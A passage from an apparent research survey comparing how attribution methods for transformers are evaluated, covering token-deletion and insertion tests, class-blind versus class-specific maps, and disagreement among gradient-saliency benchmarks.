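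All tests that remove tokens also risk measuring the model's reaction to unfamiliar input instead of the loss of evidence. The studies deal with this in different ways. You and colleagues block attention to the removed token and list the resulting shift as a limitation. Liu and colleagues average the results of deleting the token, blocking attention to it and replacing it with a placeholder. Mehri and colleagues leave image patches out of the input but keep the positions of the others. Achtibat and colleagues use the gap between two curves because earlier work found it more robust than a single curve.

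When Mehri and colleagues started from an empty image and inserted patches, random scores did very well, because Vision Transformers are robust enough to recognise an object from a random selection of its patches. Random scores did poorly when patches were deleted instead. Methods that did well at deletion tended to do worse at insertion, so reporting only one of the two tests can unintentionally favour a method.

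The choice of output also matters, because a test based on the probability of one class puts class-blind maps, such as those of rollout, ALTI and GlobEnc, at a disadvantage. Chefer and colleagues repeated their deletion test with maps for the correct class instead of the predicted one. Their method's score improved from 17.03 to 16.04, but they left out rollout because its map is the same for every class. Atad and colleagues instead measured the change in the final vector, which is fairer to class-blind maps but includes changes that don't affect the answer. Part of the gap between rollout and GAE arises because GAE explains a particular class and rollout doesn't. This difference can't explain why rollout does worse than chance on LLaMA 2, because a map of the tokens that generally matter should still beat a random order.

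Gradient saliency is no more reliable as a standard. Mohebbi and colleagues point out that different gradient methods often disagree, and they recommend tasks where the deciding word is known in advance. But the model may not use the evidence a person considers decisive. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge this for their question-answering test, which assumes that the model relies only on the marked answer. Even with the same marked answers, the ranking of methods depends on the metric. On Mixtral 8x7B, GAE's top token fell within the answer 91% of the time, compared with 82% for GradCAM, a method that weights only the last layer's attention by its gradient. But when the researchers compared all positively scored tokens with the answer, GradCAM's overlap was 0.72 and GAE's was 0.40.
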